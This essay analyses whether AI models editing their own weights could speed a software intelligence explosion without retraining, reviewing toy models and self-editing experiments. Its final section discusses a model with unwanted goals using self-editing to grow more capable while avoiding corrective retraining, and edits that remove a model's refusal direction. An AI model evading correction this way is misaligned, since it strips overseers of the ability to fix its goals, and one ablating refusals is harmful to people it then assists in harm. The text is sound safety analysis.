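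If AI systems took over AI research, their software might improve faster and faster, even without more computer chips. Each new generation would still have to be trained. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much this training would slow the improvement.

Without retraining, the note's central estimate is that software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Retraining adds a second step, so doubling the overall pace means doing both the research and the training in half the time. Five doublings make the research twice as fast. A sixth halves the computation needed to train an equally capable model, so training also takes half as long. The pace therefore doubles after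 six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters much more in the extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, because it raises the number to two.

Forethought also built a toy model that begins when the first AI able to do all AI research has just finished a 100-day training run, with software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In one version, half the computing power goes to research and half to continual retraining, while in the other, all of it goes to research and every improvement is used immediately.

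The version without retraining is simple enough to solve by hand. Let $S$ be the efficiency of the software, starting at 1, and let $N$ be the number of doublings after which the pace doubles. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = g\,S^{1+1/N},$$

and $S$ becomes infinite at $t = N/g$. With $N = 3$ and an initial doubling time of 1.2 months, $g = \ln 2/1.2 \approx 0.58$ per month, and the explosion takes about 5.2 months. Forethought's spreadsheet gives 5. In reality, progress would run into some other limit before infinity.

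| Doublings before the pace doubles ($N$) | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 30 days | Months with retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The initial doubling time also differs between the rows, from 1.4 months in the first to half a month in the last. Retraining slows progress far more here than the 20% in the first analysis, because the toy model still has long training runs after research has already sped up tenfold, while the first analysis assumes they shrink throughout. Forethought concludes that retraining wouldn't stop the acceleration, but would probably keep it from finishing within ten months unless training runs had already become much shorter or improvements that need no retraining were large.

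### If edits replaced some, most or all of the retraining

Suppose for now that an edit could achieve anything a training run can. Replacing all retraining with edits would then cut the middle row from 16 months to about 5. If edits instead shortened the first run from 100 days to 30, the middle row would fall to about 10 months.

Partly replacing retraining accelerates progress less than those numbers suggest. For example, a cycle might consist of 12 months of research followed by 3 months of training, roughly in line with Forethought's figures for current models.

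| Generations that need retraining | Average cycle now | Average cycle with research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 months | 4.2 months |
| One in three | 13 months | 2.2 months |
| None | 12 months | 1.2 months |

Editing saves little time until research is fast, when it saves a great deal. But as long as some retraining remains, doubling the pace of research again means halving the time retraining takes. By Forethought's reasoning, that still requires six doublings rather than five. Replacing part of the retraining with editing gives a one-off gain in speed, but only eliminating retraining brings the number back to five.

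Editing weights can't deliver every improvement, though. Forethought's version of self-improvement without retraining involved better prompts, better tools and more efficient inference. A better training algorithm helps only once someone trains a model with it, and a larger architecture needs weights that the old network doesn't have. The amount of retraining that edits could replace therefore depends on the kind of improvement.

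### Repairing faults

Editing has worked best for repairing a faulty model. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that gets stuck in loops, edit itself. The model read statistics and sample values from a few of its matrices and proposed a change, which a fixed program kept if the edited model solved more practice questions. The edited model then proposed the next change. In the best runs, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. One edited model reached 24.2% on MATH-500 with changes to only 16 numbers, which control how quickly its first layer forgets what it has read.

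The search for a repair can also be much cheaper than the first experiments suggested. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, went through the logs of Astra's edit to the same model. Astra found the looping direction $u$ in 15 minutes, then spent about 8 hours deciding which columns to change and by how much. Barry noticed that the second job is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. If $h$ lists the activity of the neurons at one token and $v$ lists how strongly each column should push along $u$, the task is to minimize $\sum_j |v_j|$ subject to

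$$v \cdot h \leq -\delta \ \text{ on looping tokens}, \qquad |v \cdot h| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ on productive tokens}.$$

In practice no $v$ meets every condition, so the program penalizes violations. Solving it took a couple of runs of about a minute each. The resulting edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit, and changed an eighth as many weights. Barry also replaced Astra's direction with one from a simple repetition detector. This removed the language model from the procedure, and the edit still scored 47.8%.

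So repairs are hard to find largely because of current tools. But even with better tools, the number of faults would limit how much editing could improve a model, because an editor can fix only what is wrong. Ling and colleagues found that nearly every answer an edit made correct was one the original model had never finished. A model that already finishes its answers can't improve in this way.

### Updating knowledge and adding skills

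The main limit on adding new knowledge is that the AI must get the information from somewhere, and no editing tool can remove that limit. A better tool could improve how the model uses a new fact, since current edits seldom carry over to the fact's implications. So far, the more developed approach still uses training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model rewrote new material into its own training data and chose the training settings, but gradient descent changed the weights. When an AI needs to use new facts quickly, retrieval may be enough, as it requires neither editing nor training.

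Adding a narrow skill requires an algorithm for that skill and room in the network. Rivadeneira Quintero combined the circuits that an AI agent had written for six subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The circuits raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score across all 24 subtasks from 19.95 to 41.05. A model from the same family with nearly five times as many weights scored 35.0. The score on the other 18 subtasks didn't change, and neither did the answers to 15,845 questions from five other tests. Rivadeneira Quintero writes that the circuits "do not make the model better in general".

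The smaller model overtook the larger one by becoming nearly perfect at a quarter of the exam. A better editor could write such circuits faster and for more tasks. It could also work out some algorithms itself, as the agent did for two of the subtasks. But each new circuit makes the network a little larger, and an AI could add thousands of them without getting better at choosing what to research next.

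### Raising general ability

Nobody has an algorithm for general ability that could be written into a model's weights, so an editor has to find improvements by trying changes and measuring the results. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B do this for five generations. In each generation, the current model answered 500 new maths problems, compared its activations on right and wrong answers, and wrote eight candidate edits in separate sessions. A fixed program graded each candidate on 500 hidden problems and merged the best one into the weights if it beat the current model. The merged model then wrote the next edits.

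Accuracy on the hidden problems rose by 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points in the first four generations and did not rise in the fifth. On a separate test that played no part in choosing the edits, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75% (from 1,526 to 1,555 correct answers out of 2,000). The total gain on the hidden problems was larger, at 2.50 points, probably in part because picking the best of eight candidates each time favors lucky scores. The model also solved 11 more of the 500 test problems at least once in four attempts, so the edits may have done more than make it more consistent, though this is still a small gain in one subject.

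Gains this small take a lot of computing power to confirm. The third generation's 0.10 points came from two more correct answers in 2,000, and a gain one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many questions to detect. Each generation already required 20,000 answers of up to 16,384 tokens each, 16,000 of them to grade the candidates. As the easy faults run out, an editor uses more and more of the computing power it saved on training to test whether its edits work.

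Testing edits on only a few questions lets bad ones through. Ling and colleagues first tested each edit on 64 practice questions, and in more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit, accuracy on other questions fell. With 256 questions, this still happened in a third of such rounds on the harder benchmark. Their ordinary runs also stalled. They chose three runs on that benchmark in advance, to keep luck out of the choice, and continued each for eight rounds from an already improved model. One gained three points, one ended where it started, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%. An agent may not notice that it has stalled, since the agents Marasini and colleagues tested could not tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

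No theorem rules out large general gains from editing, and the reachability argument also applies to them. An editor that understood how a model reasons might find improvements that trial and error would miss. But it would still have to learn what works from data or from attempts at problems, and the more it did this, the more its work would resemble training.

### Editing a weaker model and editing oneself

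Most of the large gains came from a strong model editing a much weaker one, as when GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B. Such an editor has several advantages over a model editing itself.

A strong model can write an algorithm into a weak one because it knows things the weak one doesn't. A model editing itself has no such advantage, since whatever it knows is already somewhere in its weights. Self-editing can still make that knowledge quicker to use, for example by letting the model immediately give an answer that would otherwise take pages of reasoning.

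A model that edits itself needs thinking that is free of the fault it is trying to fix. Ling and colleagues had to switch off thinking mode, where the loops occur, whenever their model acted as the editor. Fan and colleagues compare one of their results to a broken robot fixing itself, but in that experiment an undamaged model repaired the damaged copy. A model with the same damage could hardly have run the session.

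Both kinds of editor need tools to read large networks, so size matters less than it may seem. The 27-billion-weight model in Zhang and Li's experiment had a context of 131,072 tokens, so it could read only a tiny part of its weights as text. It worked from summaries and programs instead, as Astra did with the larger networks.

In Ling and colleagues' evaluation, the small model scored 49.5% on MATH-500 with Astra's best edit and 32.2% with its own best edit. On GSM8K the gap was under five points. The small model's successful edits didn't seem to come from understanding. It made 62% of its edits to layer 0 when its list of matrices started with that layer, but only 2.9% when the list was in random order. It also often copied into the edit a statistic it had just read. Random edits under the same rules matched its edits on GSM8K but not on MATH-500, where random search needed about 70% more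 attempts to find any improvement.

These results weaken Fan and colleagues' conclusion that self-editing emerges with scale, because a model with 0.8 billion weights succeeded when a fixed program tested its proposals and discarded the bad ones. However, that model had a fault that was unusually easy to fix. Scale may matter most when the model has to run its own experiments and judge the results.

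The growth Yudkowsky described requires that improving the model also make it a better editor. Ling and colleagues tested this by having the original model edit a separate copy that solved the problems. On average, this unchanged editor did about as well as one that received its own edits. In Zhang and Li's experiment, the largest gain came from the unedited model. So far, then, the improvements haven't compounded, but both experiments are short, and making a model better at school-level maths may do little for its skill at editing networks.

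### Would an edited model keep its goals?

An AI that trains a successor faces the same problem its developers did, because the successor's goals depend on the training data and rewards and may differ from what anyone intended. An edit starts from a system that already has the AI's goals and leaves most of the weights unchanged. Zhang and Li limited each change to a rank of 64 and to 10% of the matrix's size. They also stored every edit as a short program that a person can read and reverse. Gated circuits like Rivadeneira Quintero's are safer still, because they do nothing while their gates are closed.

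But a small change to the weights can be a large change in behaviour. Sixteen numbers more than tripled a model's maths score, and Astra's maths edit roughly tripled a score for following instructions. An edit could affect goals just as widely. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on a single direction in its activations, and that removing this direction makes the model comply. Self-editing models have used the same operation to remove other directions:

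$$W' = W - \alpha\,uu^\top W.$$

If $r$ is the refusal direction and $x$ is the input to the matrix, the amount written along $r$ becomes

$$r^\top W'x = r^\top Wx - \alpha\,(r\cdot u)\,(u^\top Wx).$$

Refusal is unaffected only if $r$ and $u$ are at right angles. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose hidden state has 1,024 entries, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/32. Astra's final edit used $\alpha = 6$ on the columns it changed. With a typical overlap, it would shift those columns' output along $r$ by about a fifth of their original output along $u$. The self-editing experiments chose their edits by accuracy on maths problems, which wouldn't show whether this shift is harmless. Ling and colleagues warn that such edits may introduce behaviour that a maths benchmark doesn't measure.

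Reading the edit may not reveal it either. A program that adds 0.5 to a setting in every layer is easy to read, but it's hard to tell from the program how the model's values will change. The editor's own explanation can be worthless. In Ling and colleagues' logs, one entire explanation was "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from a practice answer. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. An editor that doesn't understand why its change helps can't be expected to know what else the change does. Astra also couldn't detect flattery from the weights alone.

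Small shifts in a disposition can also add up, as interference between fact edits does. Random shifts would partly cancel, but the selection rule might keep selecting edits that push in the same direction, for example because a less cautious model scores better. A single training run can do as much damage, but developers usually test a newly trained model thoroughly before release and are less likely to do so after every small edit.

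Keeping a model's goals stable through an edit is an advantage if those goals are good. But a model with goals its developers would want to remove could use editing to become more capable while avoiding the retraining that might have changed them.

Editing is therefore the safer choice for a narrow repair that developers test as carefully as a new model, but the case for it weakens as edits become broader or more frequent. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every self-edited model for safety and approve it before use. These checks reduce the time that editing saves. In the earlier example with fast research and no retraining, a month of safety tests would lengthen the cycle from 1.2 months to 2.2, the same as retraining one generation in three.
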